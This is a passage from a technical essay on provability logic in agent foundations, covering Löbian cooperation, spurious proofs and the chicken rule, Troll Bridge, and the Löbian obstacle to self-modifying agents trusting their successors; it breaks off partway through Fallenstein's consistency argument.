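Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, which would give x immediately. The proof of Payor's lemma instead uses the lemma's hypothesis a second time, so it doesn't need the self-referential sentence ψ or internal necessitation.

Critch's theorem concerns three agents, A, B and C, which may use different proof systems as long as each extends PA. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □P now mean that all three systems prove P. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. This is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma with E in place of x. The new □ satisfies necessitation and distribution because each system does, so the lemma applies and all three agents cooperate.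 The same argument works for any finite number of agents.

Löb's theorem implies that three agents would also cooperate if each waited for proof that the other two would cooperate. Critch prefers the new method because it takes about six lines of logic, while using Löb's theorem takes about eighteen, including the theorem's proof.

A reader of Critch's post objected to the agents' rule. An "if–then" statement is true whenever its if-part is false, so an agent that proved "there is no proof that everyone cooperates" would also have proved □E → E, and would cooperate. The reader questioned why anyone would build an agent that cooperates on discovering that there is no case for cooperation. By Löb's theorem, an agent with a consistent proof system will never make this discovery. The objection is therefore harmless for agents with unlimited search, although this defence relies on the theorem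 that the new method was meant to avoid.

In the two-agent version of the rule, A cooperates exactly when PA proves □A → B, meaning that if A provably cooperates, then so does B. This is equivalent to FairBot's rule, under which A cooperates exactly when PA proves that B does. If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so A cooperates. Conversely, if A cooperates, then PA proves □A → B. PA can also confirm that this proof exists, and hence that A cooperates, so it proves A and then □A. From □A and □A → B it proves B. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum post that collects equivalent definitions, speculates that every unexploitable modal agent that cooperates with itself and consults no third parties may be equivalent to FairBot.

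In PA, then, Payor's lemma gives a simpler proof but no new behaviour. Its advantage would be in other settings. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic of □ that has necessitation and distribution, whereas Löb's theorem does not.

Payor had a different motive for looking beyond Löb's theorem. He describes his idea as examining what the opponent is thinking, but assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether we cooperate, the answer is yes. This breaks the loop where the opponent's reasoning turns to our action, the one thing we control. A commenter on Critch's post argues that the Löbian proof is a poor model of how agents ought to cooperate. On this view, an agent should see that its action affects what the other does, notice that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it for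 that reason. FairBot never compares the results of cooperating and defecting, and its rule does not mention the payoffs.

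## What goes wrong when an agent chooses by proving what its own choices would lead to?

An agent that did compare payoffs would work out what each available action leads to and take the best one. It could use proofs for this too. Let A be the agent's program, and let U be a program for the whole situation, which runs A at one or more points and outputs the payoff. A can refer to its own code and to U's. It chooses in two steps:

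1. For each action a, search for a proof in PA of "if A does a, the payoff is u", for some number u.
2. Take the action with the highest proved u.

Proof-based rules like this one grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent works out the expected payoff of each policy by supposing that its own algorithm always follows that policy, then picks the policy with the highest payoff. The proof-based version replaces this supposition with a statement in arithmetic of the form "if the agent makes this choice, it gets this payoff", which the agent tries to prove.

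The agent has to deduce which parts of U depend on its action, because U may contain a copy or predictor of the agent that is written in different code and not marked as such. Substituting each action for A in U's code would miss these parts, though *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) grants that it would evaluate the actions correctly in simple cases.

The trouble is that in arithmetic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent does not take some action, the sentence "if the agent takes this action, it gets a million" is true, and so is "if the agent takes this action, it gets nothing". When U and A are ordinary programs that halt, PA can prove all of these sentences, because it can prove what A does by following A's execution step by step.

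### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which the right choice is obvious. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. U outputs the amount the agent takes. The agent spends some time searching for a proof of a pair of statements, "if I take 5, I get x" and "if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

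We would expect it to find no such proof and take 10. But if the search is long enough, it takes 5. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent finds a proof of a pair with x greater than y, so it takes 5.
2. U then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is true because its if-part is false.
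4. Both halves are true, so P is true.

This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the agent finds a proof and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten dollars because it can prove that taking them pays nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects them. The proof contains no error. PA also proves the pair we wanted, "if I take 5, I get 5" and "if I take 10, I get 10", directly from U's code. The two pairs are consistent, and together they imply that the agent does not take 10, which is true.

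Thinking longer would not correct the mistake, since every further theorem the agent proves is consistent with the mistake. Experience would not correct it either, because an agent that never takes the ten dollars never observes the payoff of taking them. Replacing proofs with conditional probabilities does not help, because an agent that is certain it won't take the ten dollars has to divide zero by zero to calculate the expected payoff of taking them.

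For an agent that stops searching after a fixed time, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. That version requires that PA can confirm that a short proof exists without using an enormously longer proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that polynomial growth in the length of the confirming proof is enough.

Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" in setting up the example. Their agent takes 5 if its search succeeds and 10 if it fails, and as with FairBot, Löb's theorem leads to the action that follows success. They also consider an agent that accepts any proved pair and takes whichever action looks better. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first.

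### Taking any action that one has proved one will not take

Vladimir Nesov found a fix in 2011. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks, for each action a, for a proof of "I will not take action a". If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. People call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

If PA is sound, the agent never uses the rule, because a proof that the agent will not do a would cause it to do a, and PA would have proved something false. The rule still prevents spurious proofs. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem PA proved "if I take 10, I get 0". Since it also proves "if I take 10, I get 10", it would prove that the agent does not take 10. The agent would then take 10, so PA would be unsound. A sound PA therefore proves only the real payoffs, and the agent takes the ten dollars.

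Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, combined the rule with unlimited search. The agent has an oracle, which it uses only to learn whether a formal system S proves a given sentence. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If S proves that the agent will not do a, for some action a, do a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if I do a, the payoff is u". If there is none for some action, give up.
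3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev tested this agent on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. The agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Slepnev's version the predictor runs the agent's program, so U runs A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to determine the payout.

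The proof has two parts. First, S can show from U's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Second, S proves no other payoffs. If S also proved that taking one box pays $42, the two conflicting payoffs would let it prove that the agent does not take one box. The first step of the algorithm would then make the agent take one box, so S would have proved something false and would be unsound. So if S is sound, the agent compares the correct figures and takes one box.

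We can prove this about the agent, but S cannot. If S proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove that the agent does not take both, which the chicken rule excludes. Our argument assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove.

Slepnev uses this to define an optimal choice in a universe where only one choice ever happens. The agent always takes the action that S proves to be best, provided S proves a payoff for every action. The same reasoning works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs. In replies under the post, Slepnev is more cautious about other games, because some actions in asymmetric games often have no provable payoff.

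The repair has drawbacks even where it works. Benson-Tilsen calls it "not a wholly satisfactory solution", because the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious substitute is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

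### What the agent loses when search order matters

Slepnev's earlier version had no oracle and searched for proofs up to a fixed length. The programmer had to choose this limit, which the description of the universe did not determine. Removing the limit creates a different problem if the agent still stops at the first proof it finds, because that proof may be spurious.

An agent with a finite search can still use the chicken rule if it searches somewhat further for proofs of "I will not do a" than for proofs about payoffs. A proof of a spurious payoff for a, combined with a proof of the real one, gives a proof of "I will not do a" that is only slightly longer than the two together, so the extended search would find it. But how much further the agent must search depends on the length of the real proof, so the programmer again has to know something about the universe in advance.

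Another idea is to trust short proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, the real payoffs follow from a few lines of code, while the spurious proof has to use Löb's theorem. One reader of Slepnev's post suggested ignoring "if P, then Q" when "not P" has a shorter proof. A reply pointed out that someone could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which would bring back the Löbian trap. Any guarantee would then depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs.

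Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly the case of an agent that has an oracle, so it misses no proofs, but has no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows, and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. The order matters in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that for taking 5, the agent tries the payoff 5 first.

- *For taking 10, it tries 0 first.* If PA proved that the agent does not take 10, every payoff for taking 10 would be provable, so the agent would record 0. It would compare this with 5 and take 5. A proof that it does not take 10 would thus make itself true, so by Löb's theorem there is one, and the agent takes 5.
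- *For taking 10, it tries 10 first.* The real payoff is provable, so the agent records 10 and takes the ten dollars.

For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff it tried. If PA proves any payoff other than the true one, it also proves that the agent does not take the action, and therefore proves the first payoff the agent tried. Benson-Tilsen shows how to calculate the agent's choice from these two payoffs for each action, without searching for proofs.

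It follows that only one strategy guarantees the best available payoff, whatever the true payoffs are. For every action, the agent must first look for a proof that it leads to a payoff higher than any the universe can give, or to the highest possible payoff if there is one. A proof that the agent will not take some action would then also prove that taking it leads to that payoff, so the agent would take it. This is the chicken rule in another form. The theorem covers only this simple class of agents, but within the class no less drastic strategy avoids spurious proofs.

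### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem for the chicken rule, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge but can also take a worse, safe route through the stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
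|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing pays 10, or that it pays 0, the same as not crossing. Otherwise it does not cross. It has no separate chicken rule but behaves as if it had one, because if PA proved that the agent does not cross, PA would also prove that crossing pays 10, and the agent would cross.

Let C stand for "the agent crosses" and C → −10 for "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument takes place inside PA.

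| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(C → −10) | supposition |
| 2 | C | supposition |
| 3 | □(C → 10) or □(C → 0) | line 2; the agent crosses only if it has such a proof |
| 4 | □(not C) | lines 1 and 3; crossing cannot have two different payoffs |
| 5 | □□(C → 10) | line 4; a proof of "not C" yields a proof of C → 10, and PA can verify that proof |
| 6 | □C | line 5; PA proves that the agent crosses if C → 10 is provable |
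| 7 | □(0 = 1) | lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | The payoff is −10 | lines 2 and 7, and the troll's rule |
| 9 | □(C → −10) → (C → −10) | lines 1 to 8, with both suppositions removed |
| 10 | C → −10 | line 9 and Löb's theorem |

So PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, so the agent takes the stream even though the bridge was safe.

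The original post applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this is invalid in general, because the theorem requires PA to have proved the hypothesis without any suppositions. Removing both suppositions at line 9 resolves the objection.

The forum tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* translates Slepnev's kind of agent into provability logic. The chain of worlds used to determine the outcomes of matches between modal agents therefore also provides a quick check of Troll Bridge.

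| World | PA | Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inconsistent | crosses | −10 |
| 1 and later | consistent | does not cross | 0 |

At world 0, PA is inconsistent and everything is provable, so the agent crosses and the troll blows up the bridge. "Crossing gives 10" and "crossing gives 0" are both false there, so neither is provable at any later world, and the agent doesn't cross at those worlds. Since the agent crosses only at world 0, where the outcome is −10, C → −10 holds at every world, which is the condition for PA to prove it.

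### Is it a mistake not to cross?

Demski does not object to the agent's refusal to cross, since the safety of the bridge depends on the consistency of PA, which an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up looks wrong, because it ought to be unsure. The agent also seems to treat the consistency of PA as something it can control by choosing whether to cross.

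One commenter replied that the reasoning looks sane when restated. In this version, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. This seems backwards, because we should judge players by their moves. The commenter replied that without a proof of the checkmate, a rule of thumb against risking the queen is sensible.

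Demski conceded part of this, agreeing that it can be reasonable to expect further mistakes after a move that looks foolish. The expectation is unreasonable only if it is the sole reason the move looks foolish. Demski also came to think that the proof-based agent might be reasonable by this standard, because its inability to prove the bridge safe gives it an independent reason not to cross.

Another commenter distinguished the agent from someone watching it. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, when deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed. This distinction is hard to turn into a rule because the proof-based agent uses the same "if" for inferring things from an action and for judging what the action would cause. Soares and Fallenstein argue in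 *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of actions that are logically impossible for them, and they treat proof search as one attempt at such a theory.

Demski acknowledges that the argument also depends on what the agent does by default. If the agent crosses whenever its search finds nothing, the proof in the table fails. Demski responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Demski also reports that some defenders of proof-based decision rules consider the problem unfair, because they think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that its action controls whether PA is consistent. Demski regards this as the crux of the dispute.

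### The version with probabilities

Demski finds the agent's reasoning harder to defend when the agent can weigh risks. In this version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. If it assigns probability zero to either crossing or not crossing, it takes that action, which is the chicken rule again. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it does not cross if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

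Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the payoff is −10. As before, if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. The agent's logic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing pays −10.

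The size of the loss hardly matters to this argument. The agent would still refuse to cross if it stood to lose 0.000001 units of utility in the explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. Its refusal is hard to describe as caution, because it would be certain that crossing leads to the explosion, rather than weighing a small risk against a large gain.

Several commenters expected a more realistic agent, which has not yet worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, to cross before it found the proof. Demski claims that an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, would cross safely many times, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. The post does not include a proof of this, so the claim is less well supported than the two arguments above. When a reader questioned whether Löb's theorem applies to a limited search,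 Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem and accepted that this version needs extra assumptions.

Making the agent occasionally cross at random does not help if the troll counts random exploration as a dumb reason for crossing. Exploration resembles the chicken rule here, since both make the agent take actions it had no good reason to expect of itself. An agent that learns only by trial and error may fail to cross if it starts out pessimistic, but no proof forces it to fail, and it can still cross if it starts out optimistic enough.

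One reader proposed that the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful. Demski replied that someone would first have to explain how the agent knows when to stop. The harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before its other beliefs had become reliable.

Demski's preferred solution is to let the agent learn from experience what its actions lead to, even where its logic implies something else. After many safe crossings, it would expect the next one to be safe. The drawback is that the agent's expectations about an action can disagree with what it can prove about that action. Demski accepts this, arguing that any agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will fail at Troll Bridge.

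*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) presents the two problems as a dilemma. If an agent always complies with a proof that it will take some action, spurious proofs can lead it to any action. If it is willing to defy such a proof, it is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Casper suggests that a very capable system could have a weakness like this that doesn't affect its ordinary behaviour but that an adversary could exploit. The paper supports this hypothesis with thought experiments, not tests on real systems.

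More recent work has moved away from agents that act only on proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem makes it hard for a proof-based agent to show that its later versions will keep its properties. This change does not by itself solve Troll Bridge, because the second agent there also maximises expected utility.

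## Why can an agent not prove that its successor is trustworthy?

A capable program can write another program or rewrite itself. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked when an agent that acts only on proofs would approve such a step. Their agent has a goal that every outcome either achieves or fails to achieve, and it knows the laws of its environment completely. It takes an action only if it proves, in its formal system S, that the action achieves the goal. Any such action is acceptable, because the agent doesn't compare payoffs.

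The agent may also build a successor that follows the same rule. If it can approve that successor, the successor can approve another by the same reasoning, and so on. This is called tiling because the design and its goal repeat like tiles on a floor. In *Tiling Agents*, markov and Bagiński ask how the original agent can trust the later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky defends demanding a proof even though engineers usually rely on tests. An agent that rewrites itself many times must keep its goal intact through every rewrite. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the agent would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. Testing leaves a risk of this kind each time. The conclusion of a valid proof can be false only if an axiom is false,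 so a thousand proofs from the same axioms do not add a thousand separate risks. Yudkowsky adds that the first rewrites would take place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than most of the world.

### Approving a design without foreseeing its decisions

An agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing the successor's exact future actions. This is Vinge's principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If the agent could predict all of these actions, it could approve each one separately, but the successor would then be no better at making decisions than the agent, and there would be little reason to build it. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves. They ran it because they understood how it searched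 through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would play to win.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a report by Fallenstein and Soares on this kind of reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant explain that standard decision theory is of little help here because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its successor will choose rationally, it can also work out what the successor will choose, so it does not need to rely on trust.

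In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setting, the principle allows the agent to prove statements about all of the successor's actions at once, but not to go through the successor's decisions one by one. For example, the agent may prove that the successor's motors never start until the successor has checked a valid proof.

### Deriving the Löbian obstacle

Let b be any action available to the successor, and let G(b) be the statement that b achieves the goal. The original paper uses an ordinary "if–then" statement here, which is true of any action the successor does not take. We can avoid spurious proofs by making G(b) a statement about the environment alone, namely that its laws lead from b to the goal. Let S′ be the successor's system, and let □′P mean that S′ proves P. An idle successor counts as harmless, so an agent that proves line 3 can approve the successor.

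| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every b, if the successor does b, then □′G(b). | the successor's code |
| 2 | For every b, □′G(b) → G(b). | trust in the successor's proofs |
| 3 | For every b, if the successor does b, then G(b). | lines 1 and 2 |

The agent can verify line 1 by reading the successor's code, which bans acting without proof. But line 1 establishes only that the successor has a proof that b works. To conclude that b works, the agent also needs line 2, that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true.

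Suppose the successor uses the agent's own system, so that S′ is S. Line 2 is then the self-trust principle for every statement of the form G(b). If S proves line 2, it proves □G(b) → G(b) for each action b, so by Löb's theorem it also proves G(b) for each b. The agent can therefore prove line 2 only if it can already prove that every action available to the successor achieves the goal. If one of those actions would fail, a sound S cannot prove line 2, a limitation known as the Löbian obstacle.

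For example, suppose the goal is to keep a greenhouse above freezing, and one possible action is to switch off the heater. The agent can prove that this would let the greenhouse freeze. For this action, line 2 amounts to the claim that S does not prove "switching off the heater keeps the greenhouse above freezing". The agent cannot prove this claim, because a consistent S cannot prove that any given statement is unprovable in S. The agent knows that the action is bad and that its successor acts only on proofs, but it cannot deduce from the successor's rule that the heater will stay on without the premise that S is consistent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains that a successor with an inconsistent system could prove that any action achieves the goal.

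Giving the successor a stronger system does not help. Suppose S′ proves everything that S proves, and S can verify this. Then □G(b) implies □′G(b), which implies G(b) by line 2. So S proves □G(b) → G(b), and Löb's theorem applies as before. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that adds new mathematical axioms to the old ones, although a self-improving agent might well want to add them.

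The same difficulty affects standard models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* examines several logics that researchers use to model agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. S4 and S5 have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and KD45 has the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. These logics are consistent, but if we add self-referential sentences like ψ to their languages, either axiom leads to a contradiction by Löb's theorem. The paper concludes that these logics are unsuitable for modelling agents that reason about themselves.

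### Trust runs out after finitely many generations

An agent can, however, trust a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. More exactly, for every formula P(x), Tₙ₊₁ has the axiom that P(x) holds for every number x for which Tₙ proves P(x). If PA is sound, so is every Tₙ. An agent that uses Tₙ₊₁ gets line 2 directly from its axioms when its successor uses Tₙ.

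| Generation | System | Systems it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂, T₁, T₀ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁, T₀ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ (PA) | only fragments of PA |

Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the end of the line. Starting with a system that combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on doesn't prevent it either. An agent with that system can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but it has to choose a particular n, and after n more generations the line is back at PA. Ordinals extend the numbering past infinity, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so these longer lines end too.

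Each step down also reduces what the successor can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new branches in response. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut in. PA can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height, and it has the axiom that what PA proves is true. If an agent that uses T₁ hands over to a successor that uses PA, the successor can't prove this theorem.

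Anyone who accepts that PA is sound can see that a line of agents all using PA would never act on a proof of something false. But the agents cannot prove this, so their own rule forbids them to build the next one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some ways around the obstacle by changing the logic, though each has drawbacks.

### One agent and its own later decisions

The obstacle can arise even if the agent never builds a successor. Suppose an agent decides on Monday whether to buy materials and on Tuesday how to use them. Whether buying them achieves the goal depends on what it does on Tuesday. The agent knows that on Tuesday it will act only on a proof in S, so line 1 holds with "the agent on Tuesday" in place of "the successor". To conclude that Tuesday's action will be right, it needs line 2 for its own system, which Löb's theorem rules out. Demski and Garrabrant state the general result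 that agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning.

Even deciding to think for longer raises the problem. *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player that has a model of itself and is deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. It would not do so if it expected to spend that minute trying to lose, but it cannot predict exactly what it will think. If it needed a proof that its later conclusions would be right, it would be stuck like the agent on Monday.

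Readers of Yudkowsky's post asked why ordinary programs never have this trouble. One noted that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself, and another asked how an AI differs from a calculator in this respect. Part of the answer is that programmers usually build agents that do not reason about how they will change. A program can run again tomorrow without first approving its future behaviour. A more sophisticated agent might need to give that approval, because it would gather information in order to make better decisions later. One commenter thought this reasoning more robust than a fixed rule that information is good.

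### Could the agent check each proof itself?

The agent cannot prove in general that its successor's proofs lead to true conclusions, but it can check any particular proof. Once it has checked a proof of G(b) in S, it has proved G(b) itself and does not need to trust the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers an arrangement based on this, in which the second agent only finds proofs and may not act. A program that rewrites itself could apply this arrangement by restricting which parts of its code it may change. For instance, it might improve the part that searches for proofs, but not the part that checks them and acts.

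Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so this could work well for some tasks. But the first agent has to stay to check every proof, so it cannot hand over to a successor that works beyond its reach or acts faster than it can check. The assistant also cannot benefit from using a stronger proof system, because the first agent accepts only proofs in S.

The agent also faces this obstacle when it reasons about its own later decisions. Before it builds the assistant, it has to prove that doing so achieves the goal, and that depends on what the agent will later do with the assistant's proofs. The agent can avoid the obstacle here only if its rule lets it judge an action without considering what it will do afterwards.

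### Human self-confidence and acting without proof

People trust their own future judgement whenever they start a project without knowing exactly how they will finish it. They do so because their reasoning has mostly served them well, not because they have proved that it is reliable. The agent may have the same kind of evidence, but under its rule only a proof counts. Human self-trust is therefore not a counterexample to the derivation, but it is a good reason to doubt that a sensible agent would act on proof alone.

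The human example may offer only limited reassurance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the problem has little bearing on humans because we do not modify ourselves much. Ordinary judgement may be reliable enough for the changes a person goes through in a lifetime, but too unreliable for a mind that edits its own code a billion times.

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though according to Demski and colleagues he did not show that such agents tile. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor. The paper's own construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

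### Is this the right model to study?

Another critic of Yudkowsky's post questioned the choice of model, since a self-improving AI could also be modelled as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions according to which adjustments win more games. Yudkowsky replied that even a wrong formal model is useful at the start, because it lets people state exactly where it fails. For example, a proof remains valid when we add axioms, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. The paper's separation between finding a proof and verifying it depends on this property of proofs, so it does not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky would also have welcomed a paper about an economy that builds another economy while preserving the prices of certain basic goods.

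The critic was not persuaded, and argued that there might be ten billion models with a similar chance of describing real AI, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The critic thought it might be better to wait until people know what advanced AI will look like.

The derivation applies to any agent that needs line 2 and whose reasoning satisfies the conditions for Löb's theorem. It has no direct bearing on systems that never act on such proofs. Demski and Garrabrant also note that the positive results on trusting a future self cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above some threshold instead of seeking the best one.

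### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard doubts that proofs about the world would give an agent much security. To prove anything about what it will observe, an agent has to assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in. It also has to assume that its memory is reliable, although a physical machine's memory can fail. Hibbard therefore calls logical certainty "an illusion" and considers proofs about the environment no more reliable than statistical calculations.

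Yudkowsky's post had already answered part of this. It says that the purpose of proof is to avoid adding a new risk with every rewrite, not to guarantee absolute safety. This works as a reply to the worry about priors, because a mistaken prior is a single risk that all the rewrites share. It works less well for the worry about memory, since a fault could occur separately at each rewrite. In either case, Hibbard's objection concerns how much an approval would be worth, not whether the agent can obtain one. Even with correct priors and a perfect memory, the agent still could not prove line 2 for a successor that uses the same system as its own.

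Hibbard also argues that agents can avoid the obstacle because the universe is finite. He calculates that it has at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years, so an agent can reason about its goals without PA or any other theory of infinitely many things. In a theory about a finite domain, we can replace "for every x" with a list of all the cases, and a mechanical procedure can then settle every statement. Such a theory is consistent and complete. It cannot express its own consistency, because that is a claim about all proofs and the theory has numbers for only finitely many of them. Hibbard reports that he could not find any analogue of Gödel's theorems for such theories.

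He concedes that a real agent may lack the resources to run the procedure. Listing every case for a single "for every x" could take 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ entries, but the universe can store only about 10¹²⁴ bits. The agent would have to search for proofs instead. To rely on its successor's searches without repeating them, it would still need a version of line 2 for the proofs that the successor could find. This version may be provable because there are only finitely many such proofs, but its proof could be too long to be useful.

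The finite theory has another problem. Hibbard shows that it is consistent by reasoning about all of its statements from outside the theory. An agent could do the same only by using a stronger system than the one it was approving. A successor limited to the finite theory could not even state the corresponding claim about its own successor, so the agent would only have moved one more step down the chain of weaker systems.

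## Which changes to the logic restore trust, and what does each give up?

An agent can approve a successor if it can prove that whatever the successor proves about the successor's actions is true. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent cannot prove this when the successor's proof system is as strong as its own. Several researchers have therefore looked for a weaker form of trust that is still enough to act on. Some restrict trust to certain goals or a limited number of steps, and others give up one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem.

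Some repairs that look cautious permit every action. Suppose we call an action "acceptable" if it is safe or if S proves that it is acceptable, and let the agent take any action it proves acceptable. This rule looks cautious because a chain of proofs about proofs seems to lead back to safety eventually. But by definition, a proof that an action is acceptable makes it acceptable. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every action is acceptable, including switching off the greenhouse heater in freezing weather.

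### Goals of the form "nothing bad ever happens"

Suppose the goal is that the greenhouse never freezes, and that the environment is computable, so that for any action b and any time t, a finite calculation determines whether b leads to a frozen greenhouse at time t. Let G(b) be the statement that b achieves the goal. G(b) covers infinitely many times, but if it is false, the calculation for a single time refutes it. Logicians call statements of this form Π₁.

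For these goals, the agent needs to know only that the successor's system S′ is consistent, provided that S′ includes PA. The argument is the same as for Goldbach's conjecture. If action b leads to a frozen greenhouse at some time t, S′ can prove "not G(b)" by carrying out the calculation for t. If S′ also proved G(b), it would be inconsistent. The agent can reason this way in S, so S proves that if S′ is consistent, then □′G(b) → G(b) for every action b.

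An agent that uses PA+1 can therefore approve a successor that uses PA, as long as the goal has this form. It doesn't need the much stronger axioms stating that everything PA proves is true. The argument fails for a goal such as "the button eventually gets pressed", because no finite calculation could show that the button will never be pressed. S also still can't prove its own consistency, so the line of successors eventually ends.

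### A sequence in which every theory proves the next one consistent

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes them as D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, where the agent in generation n uses Dₙ.

The obvious definition would make each Dₙ equal to PA plus the axiom "Dₙ₊₁ is consistent", but by Löb's theorem every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let X be the statement that they are all inconsistent, and suppose PA proves X. Each theory contains PA, so it proves that the next one is inconsistent. It also has the axiom that the next one is consistent, so it is itself inconsistent, and X is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Since PA is sound, X is true.

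Fallenstein's definition adds a condition that refers to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA:

**Dₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Dₙ₊₁ is consistent".**

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof. For any particular n, PA can confirm by calculation that n does not, so Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent. But the argument against the obvious version works only if PA can prove that *every* Dₙ proves the next system consistent. That would require PA to prove that no number codes a contradiction in ZFC, which means proving that ZFC is consistent, and PA cannot do that.

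We still need to show that D₀ is consistent. Fallenstein first argues inside ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
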